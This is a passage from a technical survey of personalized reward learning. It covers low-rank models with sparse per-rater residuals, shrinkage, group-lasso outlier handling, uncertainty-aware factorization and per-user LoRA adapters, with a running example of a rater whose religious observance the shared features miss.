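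For the Netflix data, the researchers kept the 1,000 most active users and the 100 most-rated films, and built the features from a singular value decomposition of the completed rating matrix. They describe the split for only 200 users: 70 had 10% of their ratings in the training set, 70 had 50%, and 60 had 90%. Each user got one personal entry, and K ranged from 1 to 5. AMHT-LRS had a lower error than the low-rank model at every K.

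Comparing the models at the same K favors AMHT-LRS because it stores an extra number for each user. A low-rank model with K = 2 stores 2,100 numbers, about as many as AMHT-LRS with K = 1, and AMHT-LRS must also record which coordinate each user's entry refers to. Because the decomposition orders its coordinates by importance, many users might put their one entry on the same leading coordinate. Those entries would then act as another shared direction, which would violate the limit on ζ. Pal and colleagues don't report how many users chose each coordinate.

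Jester contains ratings of jokes from −10 to 10. The experiment used 100 people who had rated all 100 jokes, with 10% of the ratings used for training for 30 people, 50% for 40 and 90% for 30. With just one personal entry per user, AMHT-LRS beat separate vectors for people with little training data and for those with a lot. This is the best evidence of the three for sparse residuals, because it concerns individuals and some of them had only ten training ratings. But these people had rated every joke, so they may differ from users who rate only a few.

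In the synthetic data, each rater gave 100 noise-free responses to items with 150 features and had a residual with ten nonzero entries. AMHT-LRS had an error about 100,000 times smaller than the competing methods. The low-rank model was unlikely to do well because the squared length of the residuals was on average ten times that of the shared part. Fitting a separate vector for each rater meant estimating 150 unknowns from only 100 equations. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find sparse residuals in noise-free data that contain them, but it doesn't show that real preferences have this form.

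Pal and colleagues also replaced the linear models with small neural networks and applied the same split to all their parameters. On Netflix and Jester, AMHT-LRS again had the lowest error. On MovieLens, where many groups have plenty of data, it only roughly matched separate networks, with about a fifth as many parameters. The researchers chose the networks' training settings to minimize error on the validation ratings and then reported that same error, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for every method.

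None of the experiments includes a model that gives every feature a residual and shrinks it towards zero, so they don't show whether sparsity itself helps or whether any sensible limit on the residual would do as well.

### Keeping the personal part private

AMHT-LRS also has a version with differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one person can change the probability of any published result. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values give more privacy. The server publishes V and each rater computes w_u and b_u locally, so an unusual value such as religious observance can stay on the rater's device. The algorithm caps the size of each rater's contribution to the next V and adds random noise to the total. The privacy guarantee holds for any data, but the accuracy guarantee requires at least about (dK)^(3/2)/ε raters. That is about 350/ε for d = 50 and K = 1, and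 6 million/ε for d = 4,096 and K = 8.

In a simulation with 5,000 raters, the private version was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one at ε ≈ 2. However, each rater had 100 noise-free responses for only ten features, enough to compute an exact model from their own data without sharing any of it. *Private Model Personalization Revisited (2025)* improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy under weaker assumptions, but for a low-rank model with no residual.

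### From ratings to rewards

Reward learning differs from this theory in the features, the model and the responses. The theorem assumes that item features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so every item gives some information about every value, whereas a real item gives information about only some values. Suppose one pair in fifty has a difference of 1 on religious observance, the rest have none, and a rater's true residual on observance is 2. The average squared difference is then 0.02, so the first gradient step gives this entry an expected value of only 0.04. With 22 responses, the random error in the entry for a feature of ordinary variance is typically about σ/√22, or 0.21σ. Unless the noise is very small, a threshold low enough to keep the real value would also keep noise on many other features.

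Rescaling observance to the same variance as the other features would correct the size of the step, but about 64% of raters would still provide no evidence about observance because none of their 22 items would involve religion.

The theorem also assumes that the model is exactly right, with K shared directions and at most k personal entries per rater. Pal and colleagues call extending it beyond this case a critical direction for future work. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations (2023)* relaxes the assumption by giving each rater their own K-dimensional subspace, similar to everyone else's, and allowing a few raters to be completely different. Raters can then deviate slightly on every feature, but the theory guarantees an improvement over separate models only if the share of outliers is well below K^(−3/2), or 4.4% for K = 8.

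Replacing numerical responses with choices changes more than the loss function; for example, the suggested starting point no longer works. If we code a choice as +1 or −1, then y² is always 1, so the average of y²xxᵀ depends only on which pairs the raters saw and not on what they preferred.

Later theory covers choices, but usually without residuals. The earlier *Preference Completion (2015)* showed that a low-rank model of users and items needs about K(1 + items/users) comparisons per user, up to logarithmic factors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences (2025)* allows a part outside the low-rank structure but requires it to be vanishingly small. With 1,000 users and 50 items, the largest entry of that part must be far below 0.03, but the observant rater's residual changes the reward gap between the two recipes by 2. Even for numerical responses, *Near-optimal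 and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation (2026)* assumes that every task lies exactly in the shared subspace.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a more precise account of rater diversity for low-rank rewards learned from choices. It measures regret, the reward lost by giving users the response that the model ranks highest instead of the one they would like best. Kang proves that a simple learner's total regret stays bounded, however long it runs, if the users' weights span every direction that could change someone's best response. If they don't, regret grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class. This condition requires less than diversity in all K directions, because directions that never change the best response don't matter. The result assumes a finite set of users and a clear best response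 for each.

*Generalized Low-rank plus Sparse Tensor Estimation by Fast Riemannian Optimization* (Cai, Li and Xia, 2021) combines a low-rank part, a sparse part and yes-or-no data. (A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, so the results include matrices.) The method alternates between improving the low-rank part and assigning entries that it still fits badly to the sparse part. But each observation concerns one entry of the table. For raters, the table would have a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, so a sparse entry would be one person's exception on one pair. It couldn't predict that the same person would also reject the next recipe with a forbidden ingredient. That prediction requires attaching the exception to a feature, as AMHT-LRS does.

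*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) has the closest result for the sparse part alone. It estimates a single reward vector with k nonzero entries from n comparisons, and proves that the best possible squared error is of order k log(d/k)/n, instead of d/n without sparsity. This is the same order as for numerical responses, so in principle sparse residuals keep their advantage when the data are choices. With d = 4,096 and k = 5, sparsity reduces 4,096/n to about 34/n.

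Yao and colleagues' upper bound on the error in one person's residual has a large constant, roughly 1,300 in the Bradley–Terry model with reward gaps of at most 1. The squared error in a reward gap then can't exceed 4, so even for k = 1 and d = 4,096, the bound is uninformative until the person has made about 2,700 comparisons. Real performance is probably much better than this worst case, and sparse methods did improve accuracy on language-model data in their experiments. Their error measure covers only the pairs that the person compared, so it wouldn't detect a wrong residual for observance in a rater who saw no pair involving religion.

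## Shrinking individual terms when a rater gives few comparisons

The guarantees for sparse residuals require far more comparisons than most raters provide, but even five or fifteen comparisons contain some evidence about a rater. Shrinkage uses that evidence while limiting its influence. It pulls each individual estimate toward the shared one, more strongly when the rater has given fewer comparisons.

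### A normal prior on individual taste

Bai and colleagues use shrinkage in their model of taste in generated images. A rater's weights on 50 shared visual scores are G + b_u, and the fit chooses G and every b_u to maximize

Σ_u Σ_i log σ((G + b_u)ᵀΔ_ui) − γ Σ_u ‖b_u‖².

Here Δ_ui is the difference in scores between the image that rater u chose in pair i and the one they rejected. The first part measures how well the weights explain the choices. The second is the penalty from a normal prior on b_u with mean zero and variance 1/(2γ) for each weight. Every comparison adds a term to the first part, but each rater has only one penalty term. The same γ therefore shrinks b_u much less for a rater with 200 comparisons than for one with 15. Early stopping has a similar effect in mixed-effects HodgeRank.

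This b_u is an in-subspace deviation, but the arithmetic of shrinkage is the same for a true residual.

The data come from Pick-a-Pic, a web application where people type prompts and choose between generated images. Bai and colleagues took the 631 people with the most comparisons, held out 50 pairs from each and trained on the rest. Of these people, 390 had more than 60 training pairs, and only 66 had between 11 and 20.

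| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| G and b_u fitted together, scoring network also updated | 77.1% |
| G fitted first, then each rater's weights pulled toward it | 76.7% |
| G and b_u fitted together, scoring network frozen | 74.7% |
| Same weights for everyone, scoring network updated | 69.5% |
| Same weights for everyone, scoring network frozen | 65.9% |

Individual weights add almost 8 points, while fitting G and b_u together adds only 0.4. The 0.4-point gain understates the value of shrinkage, because the method used for comparison also shrinks raters' weights toward a common vector. Joint fitting adds 1.1 points for raters with 21–30 training pairs and 0.7 for those with 31–60, but nothing for those with 11–20, where it should help most. That last group has only 3,300 test pairs per split, so a one-point gain would be hard to detect.

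Varying γ is a more direct test. Accuracy peaked at about 77.3% with γ = 0.03 and fell to 74.7% with γ = 1, so too much shrinkage cost these raters more than two points. The best γ corresponds to a prior variance of about 17, far wider than the standard normal prior in the paper's description. (The number depends on the scale of the scores, so it doesn't carry over to other models.)

Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate weights. In a smaller test, Bai and colleagues simulated raters with known weights on five scores and estimated each rater's weights from 100 comparisons. For one rater, the estimated weight on aesthetic quality was 0 instead of 0.11, and the weight on a general preference score was 0.44 instead of 0.22. The model had probably attributed the effect of aesthetic quality to the general preference score. It still predicted 89% of that rater's held-out choices.

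Images generated with the help of the fitted rewards beat images from the unpersonalized generator in 63% of comparisons, but the judge was a language model given a profile of each person's past choices, not the person.

### How much to trust a rater's own data

The right amount of shrinkage is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose the feature differs by 1 between the options in every pair, and the rater's weight on it differs from the shared weight by b. If the rater chooses one of the options with probability p, the comparison carries Fisher information p(1 − p) about b, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of b. This is 1/4 when the rater is indifferent and smaller otherwise, so m near-indifferent comparisons carry about m/4 in total. The inverse of the total approximates the variance of an estimate b̂, which is about 4/m.

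If deviations vary across raters with mean zero and variance τ², there are two sources of information about b, the rater's own choices and the spread of other raters. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

b̃ = (m/4) / (m/4 + 1/τ²) × b̂ = mτ² / (mτ² + 4) × b̂.

The table uses τ² = 0.25. The last three columns give the average squared error over raters.

| Comparisons | Weight on own data | Error, shared weight only | Error, own data only | Error, shrunk estimate |
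|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

With five comparisons, estimating a rater separately is three times worse than ignoring how that rater differs from the others. Shrinkage beats both alternatives in every row, and its advantage is largest in the middle rows, where the two sources are about equally informative.

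Developers can estimate τ² from the variance of individual estimates across raters. If each rater gives 15 comparisons and this variance is 0.52, sampling noise explains about 0.27 of it, and the remaining 0.25 is real variation.

The formula assumes that every comparison carries information of 0.25, but a comparison carries less when the rater has a strong preference, such as 0.10 when the reward gap is 2. For a rater with b = 2 and 15 comparisons, the formula shrinks an estimate of 2 to 0.97, while the exact penalized logistic fit gives about 0.75. The normal approximation is also poor for very small m. With five comparisons, an indifferent rater gives identical answers one time in 16, and b̂ is then infinite, although the penalized fit remains finite. The formula also treats the shared weight and all the other features as known.

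The most important assumption is that every pair gives information about the feature. If only one pair in ten involves religion, m must count only those pairs. The weight on the rater's own evidence about observance is then 0.09 after 15 comparisons in total and 0.56 after 200.

### When a whole residual is worth fitting

A residual has d entries. If the features vary independently with variance 1, fitting them all adds a squared error of about 4/m for each, or 4d/m in total. Leaving the residual at zero costs ‖b_u‖², its squared length. Fitting it in full therefore pays when

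‖b_u‖² > 4d/m.

If only k entries are nonzero and someone already knows which ones, the cost drops to 4k/m. Searching for them multiplies this by roughly log d, so the condition becomes

‖b_u‖² > 4k log(d)/m.

The sparse condition is a rule of thumb, and its constant is uncertain. The observant rater from the recipe example has the residual (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), with squared length 4 and k = 1. The table shows roughly how many comparisons this rater must make before it helps to fit the residual. The longer lists add features on which the residual is zero.

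| Features | Dense fit | Sparse fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 4 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 |

The sparsity assumption makes little difference for a short list of attributes, but with 4,096 features it determines whether a personal value can be recovered. The figure of 8 comparisons is optimistic. The coin-flip example suggests that twenty is a safer minimum, or two hundred if only one pair in ten involves religion. If an embedding spreads religious observance over thousands of coordinates, the dense figure applies instead.

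With four comparisons, about what raters supply in LoRe's split of PRISM, a dense residual on 4,096 features would need a squared length above 4,096 to be worth fitting. That is a thousand times the observant rater's. (With fewer comparisons than features, the rater's choices don't even determine a separate estimate, so the dense formula is only a rough guide here.)

A normal prior suppresses the noise, but it also shrinks the real value almost to zero. Suppose residuals have an average squared length of 4, spread over 4,096 features, so τ² is 1/1,024 for each feature. After 15 comparisons on a feature, the weight on the rater's own data is 0.4%, and an observance value of 2 shrinks to 0.007. After 200 comparisons, the estimate is still only 0.09. The prior matches the residuals' average squared length, but it gives a single large entry almost no probability.

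### The cost to outliers

The squared penalty multiplies every estimate on a feature by the same factor. With τ² = 0.25 and 15 comparisons, it cuts an estimate of 2 roughly in half, whether the estimate reflects a sincere religious commitment or a chance run of careless clicks. With five comparisons, it cuts the same estimate to 0.48. In the recipe example, observance needs a weight above 0.5 to outweigh the better instructions, so the system would still recommend the recipe with the forbidden ingredient.

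Shrinkage lowers the average error but raises the expected error for any rater with b² > 2τ² + 4/m. With 15 comparisons, these are the raters whose deviations are larger than 0.88, or about 8% of raters if deviations follow a normal distribution.

Duan and Wang connect this problem to the James–Stein estimator, which pulls several noisy estimates toward their average. For four or more normal estimates with equal, known variance, it always has a lower expected total squared error than the original estimates, but it can increase the expected error of an individual estimate. Suppose that 999 raters have a true deviation of 0, one has a deviation of 10, and every estimate has a noise variance of 1. Without shrinkage, the total squared error is about 1,000. James–Stein reduces it to about 92, but roughly 82 of that comes from the one unusual rater, whose estimate falls from 10 to about 0.9. Without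 shrinkage, that rater's expected squared error would be 1.

Held-out accuracy averaged over raters has the same weakness. It can rise when a developer increases the penalty, even though the larger penalty erases the model's estimates of how a few raters differ from the rest.

### Letting clear outliers leave the subspace

Duan and Wang's method fits the shared directions, the weights and the residuals together by minimizing

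Σ_u m_u [f_u(θ_u) + λ_u ‖θ_u − V w_u‖₂], with λ_u = c√(d/m_u).

Here m_u is the number of comparisons from rater u, f_u is the average prediction loss on them, and c is a constant that can be chosen by cross-validation.

The penalty on the length of each rater's residual is a group lasso, scaled to the amount of data from that rater. Because the length is not squared, the penalty sets weak deviations to zero but shrinks strong ones by only a limited amount, so only clear outliers leave the shared subspace.

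For one feature and 15 comparisons, a threshold of 1 is about two standard errors. With that threshold, the unsquared penalty turns an estimate of 0.5 into 0 and an estimate of 2 into 1. The squared penalty gives 0.24 and 0.97 if τ² = 0.25, so the choice of penalty makes little difference to the observant rater. In a more uniform population, with τ² = 0.05, the squared penalty reduces the 2 to 0.32, which is too little to reject the forbidden ingredient. The unsquared penalty still gives 1, because its threshold depends on the noise in the rater's own data and not on how much other people vary.

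With many features, the threshold applies to the length of the whole residual and grows with √(d/m). This restates the dense break-even condition, and the method applies it without knowing ‖b_u‖ in advance. At 15 comparisons, noise alone gives an estimated residual a typical length of √(4d/m), which is 1.2 with 5 features and 33 with 4,096. If the threshold is about that high, the observant rater's residual of length 2 can leave the subspace with 5 features but cannot with 4,096. Duan and Wang name sparse high-dimensional problems as a direction for future work.

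Their main guarantee for unusual raters limits how far the penalty can move anyone. Let θ̃_u be the reward vector fitted to rater u's data alone. With high probability, the final estimate satisfies

‖θ_u − θ̃_u‖ ≤ 2λ_u/ρ

for every rater, where ρ is the smallest curvature of the expected loss near the true reward vector. This holds however far the rater is from the subspace. With the recommended λ_u, it keeps the error within a constant factor of the usual bound for separate fitting. But the theorem requires each rater to supply more than about d comparisons, multiplied by logarithmic factors. It protects outliers who have enough data for a model of their own, and says nothing about those with fifteen comparisons and thousands of features.

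A second theorem describes the benefit of sharing. Suppose every rater lies within a distance δ of a K-dimensional subspace. With K bounded and noise level σ, the largest error over raters is, up to constants and logarithms,

min(σ√(d/(mN)) + σ/√m + δ, σ√(d/m)).

The first expression adds the error in the shared directions, the error in the rater's weights, and the distance from the subspace. The second is the error of a separate model. The method achieves the smaller of the two without knowing δ. When δ is small enough compared with the noise, it sets every residual to exactly zero.

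This theorem requires more than about Kd comparisons per rater, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 32,768 for K = 8 and d = 4,096. It also assumes that no rater is an outlier. Duan and Wang prove robustness to a small share of arbitrary outliers when the shared structure is a single vector, but leave the low-rank case for future work. They did simulate the low-rank case, using 50 features and 30 raters who each gave 200 numerical responses, and made 20% of the raters outliers. The method did about as well as separate models on the outliers, while the purely low-rank model did badly.

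They also tested it on phone-sensor recordings from 30 volunteers, where the task was to tell sitting from other activities. The table gives the average test error, in percent, over 100 random splits.

| Shared structure | No residual | With unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for everyone | 3.48 | 1.12 |
| Clusters | 2.15 | 0.84 |
| Low-rank subspace | 1.30 | 0.80 |

Separate models had an error rate of 1.95%. Adding residuals to the low-rank model cut its errors by more than a third, and even a single shared vector with residuals beat the plain low-rank model. These people seem to differ in ways that a small subspace does not capture. However, each volunteer supplied 225 to 328 training examples for 101 variables, and preference datasets with thousands of features never come close to that many examples per variable from each rater.

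### Fitting the shared directions with the residuals in place

A developer could instead fit an ordinary low-rank model, freeze V, and add residuals afterwards. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, found a case where this order fails. They study tasks that share a representation only approximately, so that each may fine-tune it slightly. In the linear case, a rater with fine-tuned directions V + D_u has the reward vector

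(V + D_u)w_u = V w_u + b_u, with b_u = D_u w_u.

Fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to adding a residual, and limiting the size of D_u limits the length of b_u.

In the counterexample, the personal values concern K features that vary a lot between items, and the shared values concern the rest, which vary little. The personal part therefore explains twice as much of the variation in responses as the shared part. For language models, a shared value might be safety and a personal one might be a taste for long answers, since few pairs differ in safety but nearly all differ in length.

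A low-rank model with K directions learns the wrong subspace here, even with unlimited raters and data, because fitting the high-variance features reduces its error most. Even with residuals added for a new rater, that rater's worst-case squared prediction error is of order σ²d/m, the same as if nobody else had supplied any data. A model that allows residuals while it learns V can find the right directions and reduce the error to order σ/√m, for small fixed K and m of the same order as d.

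Chua and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with K = 2 and 1,000 training tasks. The frozen method learned the wrong subspace, and its disadvantage on new tasks grew as they increased the amount of data and the number of features together.

The counterexample depends on K being too small. All the personal values lie in one K-dimensional space, so a frozen model with 2K directions could represent every rater exactly. A developer who sees large residuals concentrated on the same features should first try adding shared directions.

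Their bound also includes a term for the error from fine-tuning to a new rater. When all features have variance 1 and residuals have length at most δ₀, this term is δ₀σ√(d/m), the geometric mean of δ₀² (the error from ignoring the residual) and σ²d/m (the error from fitting it without restriction). A geometric mean is never below the smaller of its two numbers, so once V is correct, the bound does not justify fine-tuning for a rater whose residual is below the break-even size. The bound is more favorable when a few features account for most of the variance, as in the counterexample. Chua and colleagues extend the analysis to logistic choices, but they still assume at least about d comparisons from the new rater.

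### Carrying the uncertainty along

A shrunken estimate can hide how much evidence it is based on. Suppose two raters both have an estimated deviation of zero on religious observance, but one has made 200 relevant comparisons and the other none. With τ² = 0.25, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.14 for the first rater and 0.5 for the second. A system that kept these standard deviations could ask the second rater a question about religion instead of assuming indifference.

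Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keeps a measure of uncertainty for each rater in a low-rank reward model. It processes a rater's comparisons as follows:

1. A language model encodes each comparison, and a small network converts the result into a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², in a space of 64 dimensions.
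2. The method combines these into one distribution for the rater. Its mean μ_u weights each μ_i by 1/σ_i², and its variance is σ_u² = 1/Σ_i(1/σ_i²).
3. Each of the K shared reward functions has a distribution in the same space. The rater's weights w_u are larger for the nearer ones, and they are positive and sum to one.
4. For a new pair, the method computes the weighted average μ_Δ of the K reward gaps and their weighted variance σ_Δ². It predicts the choice with probability σ(μ_Δ/√(1 + πσ_Δ²/8)).

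The last step moves predictions toward 50% when the shared rewards disagree. For example, if a rater puts equal weight on two rewards with gaps of 4 and 0, μ_Δ is 2 and σ_Δ² is 4. The predicted probability is 78% instead of the usual 88%.

On PRISM, new raters supplied an average of about ten comparisons each. VRF predicted 61.6% of their held-out choices, compared with 60.8% for PAL, 60.2% for a single pooled reward and 59.7% for LoRe. VRF was also the most accurate at every number of comparisons from one to nine, and its largest lead over PAL, 1.9 points, came with one comparison. A single comparison gives very little information about a person (its weight in the shrinkage formula would be 0.06 with τ² = 0.25), so much of that lead probably comes from a better default for unfamiliar raters.

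A test with simulated raters shows the danger of relying too heavily on a few comparisons. Each rater was a random mixture of ten existing reward models. The factorized method of Shenfeld and colleagues predicted 94.4% of choices for raters with 45 comparisons, but only 81.1% for new raters with nine. On the new raters, a pooled reward that ignored individual differences scored 90.5%, and VRF scored 95.1%. The factorized method was unstable in these experiments, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

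Weighting comparisons by their estimated precision, instead of taking a plain average, raised accuracy on PRISM by 0.7 points. Removing the adjusted probability in step 4 from the training loss had a larger effect, lowering overall accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled reward's 60.1%. VRF's predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies on PRISM, with an average gap of 0.027, against 0.084 for the pooled reward. On the larger version of a dataset of summaries, VRF's gap was slightly larger than the pooled reward's.

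VRF's treatment of uncertainty differs from shrinkage. Step 2 has no prior, so if a rater gives only one comparison, it completely determines μ_u, and only the training loss pulls raters toward the shared distributions. If those distributions all have the same variance, σ_u has no effect on the weights, because it adds the same amount to every distance. The variance in step 4 measures disagreement among the shared rewards, so a rater whose tastes are known to be mixed gets the same adjustment as one whose tastes are unknown.

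The model also has no residual. As the observant rater makes more comparisons, σ_u² generally falls, even if no mixture of the shared rewards includes observance. The model's estimated uncertainty about this person would shrink while it kept recommending the forbidden ingredient. Detecting the problem requires a separate uncertainty for b_u, or a check of whether the rater's choices keep contradicting the predictions on some topic.

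Another way to handle scarce comparisons is to create more training data. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fits a low-rank reward to each rater's comparisons, uses it to pick out, from a large pool of unlabeled responses, those the rater would very probably like or dislike, and trains again with these artificial labels. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, accuracy for new raters with 12 labeled pairs was 81.0%, compared with 78.4% for LoRe, though the standard deviations across five runs were above 2 points. The artificial labels can apply what the comparisons already reveal to more responses, but they contain no new evidence about the rater. If the fitted reward omits observance, the method may label a recipe with a forbidden ingredient as one the observant rater would like, and then train on that mistake.

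## Per-user adapters and layered residuals in neural reward models

A residual on frozen features can only reweight what those features already encode. In a neural reward model, a rater's data can also change the network that computes the features. The usual tool is an adapter, a small trainable addition to a network whose original weights stay frozen.

The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which dates from 2021. If a layer multiplies its input x by a p × q weight matrix W, LoRA adds an update to that matrix,

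ΔW = BA,

where B is p × r, A is r × q, and r is small. (This B is a factor of the update and is unrelated to the matrix of residuals.) With p = q = 4,096 and r = 32, the update has 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. AMHT-LRS limits a rater's personal parameters by setting most of them to zero, while LoRA limits their rank.

### The rank of one adapter and the rank across raters

The simplest design gives each rater a separate adapter, B_u A_u. The low rank keeps each adapter small but creates no link between raters. A thousand raters with rank-1 adapters can change the layer's output in 1,000 unrelated directions, in which case data from one rater don't help estimate another's adapter. If every rater's update is instead the same full-rank matrix multiplied by a personal number, each adapter has rank 4,096, but the adapters differ by only one number per rater. How much data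 a new rater must supply therefore depends on how adapters vary across raters, which we can't infer from the rank of a single adapter.

Comparing two raters' factors can also mislead, because different factors can give the same update, just as different V and w_u can give the same rewards. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) avoids this by comparing complete updates to examine how much separately trained adapters overlap.

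Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, link the raters by giving them all the same B:

ΔW_u = BA_u.

The N updates placed side by side form B[A_1 … A_N], which has rank at most r however many raters there are. Each rater still has rq numbers of their own, the entries of A_u. In the example, the rank is 32 and each rater has 131,072 numbers. If we flatten each update into a vector, this is the low-rank model V w_u with K = rq, which reduces to the ordinary K = r only when q = 1.

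### What a shared factor leaves free

The update adds BA_u x to the layer's output. A_u determines which patterns in the input the adapter responds to, and B determines how the output can change. Suppose x lists the five features of the recipe example, with religious observance last, and the reward is a fixed linear function of the layer's output, cᵀ(W + BA_u)x. With r = 1 and cᵀB = 1, the personal part of the reward is A_u x. Setting A_u = (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) gives the observant rater exactly the missing value, even if nobody else cares about observance.

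If raters share A instead, the personal part is cᵀB_u Ax. It depends on x only through the r combinations in Ax, so this is the ordinary low-rank model with V = Aᵀ. If A combines accuracy with brevity and warmth with formality, no choice of B_u can recover observance.

Liu and colleagues tested both choices, and sharing B gave higher accuracy for every rater and both language models. Earlier work on adapters had recommended sharing A, because separately trained A matrices tend to resemble each other. The linear example offers one possible explanation, but Liu and colleagues' adapters change only the matrices that control which words the model attends to, so they affect the reward much less directly.

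An adapter inside the network can also make the final features encode something they previously left out, as long as earlier layers represent it. For example, any capable language model represents the difference between pork and chicken, even if its reward features don't encode it. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gives some evidence that changing the features matters. On LaMP-4, a benchmark for writing headlines in an individual author's style, its reward model captured 49.1% of the improvement available from always choosing the best candidate, compared with 17.3% without the adapter. However, removing the adapter also removes any adaptation to headline writing in general, so personal taste may explain only part of the difference.

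### The data that shared adapters need

Sharing B saves less data than one might expect. The table shows how the number of comparisons required from each rater grows under the theory of Liu and colleagues, for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 32. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the entries are useful only relative to each other.

| Model | Relative requirement per rater |
|---|---|
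| Full update for each rater | 16.8 million |
| Separate adapters | 262,144 |
| Shared B, 5 raters | 157,286 |
| Shared B, 1,000 raters | 131,203 |

When raters share B, the requirement per rater is r(p/N + q). Adding raters shrinks the p/N term because they all help determine B, but each rater's own data must still determine A_u. For a square matrix, sharing can therefore at most halve the requirement.

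In return, the error bound includes a term for what the shared B doesn't capture. Each rater's bound contains the squared size of the part of their true update that lies outside the best rank-r approximation. The bound on the average error contains only the average of these squares. Suppose one rater among 1,000 has a missing part of squared size 4 and everyone else has none. Ignoring constants, this adds about 2 to that rater's bound but only 0.25 to the bound on the average. The missing part appears only in the analysis and isn't fitted, so the model has no residual in the strict sense.

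The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and the five raters who had made the most comparisons, with 5,373 training comparisons each. On the language model Llama-3 8B, the best shared-adapter version predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method. On the older GPT-J 6B, it was 66.93% compared with 66.13%. With 6,190 test comparisons, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the second difference could easily be due to chance. The competing methods included one adapter for everyone, which amounts to removing the individual part, and five separate adapters. The best shared-adapter versions first trained an adapter on pooled data and then let the A_u differ between raters.

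These raters supplied over a thousand times as much data as a typical rater in LoRe's split of PRISM, and Liu and colleagues did not vary the amount. Their settings imply about 8.4 million personal parameters per rater for Llama-3 8B, or 17 megabytes at two bytes each. Apart from the shared B, the main restraint on these parameters in practice was brief training, just three passes through the data. In *Aplaud* (2026), which also fits user-specific low-rank parameters, extending training from 5 to 10 passes lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 76.9% on one dataset and from 65.4% to 64.3% on another.

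A stricter design fits no adapter weights separately for each user. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), an encoder turns a few of a user's interactions into a short vector, and shared components turn this vector into an adapter. During training, the method infers the vector from some of a user's interactions and evaluates the resulting model on other interactions from the same user, which discourages memorization. But the observant rater gets a suitable adapter only if the shared components can produce one.

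### A layer between the population and the individual

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PALATE*, personalize the choice among retouched versions of a portrait. They use a much smaller individual term and add a level for groups of people with similar taste:

R_u = G + C_g + e_uᵀh.

All raters share the global reward G, and C_g corrects it for the rater's category g, one of five. The global network also computes a list h of 128 numbers for each image, and e_u holds the rater's personal weights on them. If we treat h as the features, e_u is a dense residual around the reward of the rater's category.

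During training, PALATE subtracts the category's average from its members' personal terms, so any taste they share has to go into C_g. A penalty also keeps the personal terms from all becoming alike. For a new rater, PALATE keeps G and C_g fixed and fits e_u with a penalty on its squared length and a cap on its size. It then shrinks e_u, more strongly when the rater has supplied fewer rankings.

Twenty-five volunteers each ranked three retouched versions of 1,000 portraits. The test used 200 new portraits and six new raters, giving 3,600 pairs.

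| Reward | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Global only | 71.83% |
| Global and correct category | 72.83% |
| Global and wrong category | 69.92% |
| Correct category and unrestrained e_u, 50 rankings | 71.85% |
| Correct category and restrained e_u, 50 rankings | 72.94% |

The category raises accuracy by one point, and adding an unrestrained personal term removes almost all of that gain. With restraints, 50 rankings from the rater improve accuracy by 0.11 points, or four more correct pairs out of 3,600. The reported 95% interval for this gain, 0.02 to 0.20 points, excludes zero but comes from resampling only six people. The restraints therefore prevented overfitting here but revealed little individual taste. Eldagla and colleagues also found datasets on which individual terms added nothing.

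The volunteers ranked the portraits under five set aesthetic styles, which built in differences between groups and may have left little individual taste within them. The personal terms helped more in training the category rewards than when added for new raters. PALATE fits these terms to the training raters, then adjusts each C_g to match its members' personalized rewards. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 1.33 points, twelve times what a new rater's own term added.

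One rater's e_u takes up 512 bytes, about 1/33,000 the size of the adapter in the Llama experiment. The global and category rewards together take up 7.3 megabytes, and the e_u terms for a million raters would add less than 500 megabytes.

### What a personal weight on h cannot express

The small size is a limitation because e_uᵀh can use only information that h contains. Suppose h has two entries for recipes, (accuracy + brevity)/√2 and (warmth + formality)/√2. The two recipes in the earlier example differ by 0.5 on accuracy, so they differ by (0.35, 0) in h. The shared reward is 0.5 higher for the forbidden recipe, but the observant rater's true gap is −1.5.

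A personal term of e_u = (−5.66, 0) produces that gap of −1.5. The model then correctly predicts that this rater rejects the forbidden recipe 82% of the time, but for the wrong reason. If the next two recipes are both permitted and one is 0.5 better on accuracy, the model gives the same gap and predicts that the rater prefers the less accurate one. More comparisons would correct this error by pulling e_u back toward zero, but the model could never learn about observance from them.

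In a real network, the limit is often less strict. With 128 entries, h may vary slightly with observance even though G ignores it. If h changes by only 0.05 between a permitted and a forbidden recipe, e_u needs a length of 40 to change the reward gap by 2. Its squared length is then 1,600, compared with 4 if h changed by 1. A penalty on squared length would be 400 times as large for the poorly encoded value and would probably suppress it.

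PALATE's inputs are 195 measurements of color, edges, image quality and the changes made by retouching. It can represent a person's wish to have a religious mark on the forehead left untouched only as far as those measurements distinguish the mark from other details. If they don't, adding rankings or enlarging e_u would not help.

### Keeping rare preferences from disappearing

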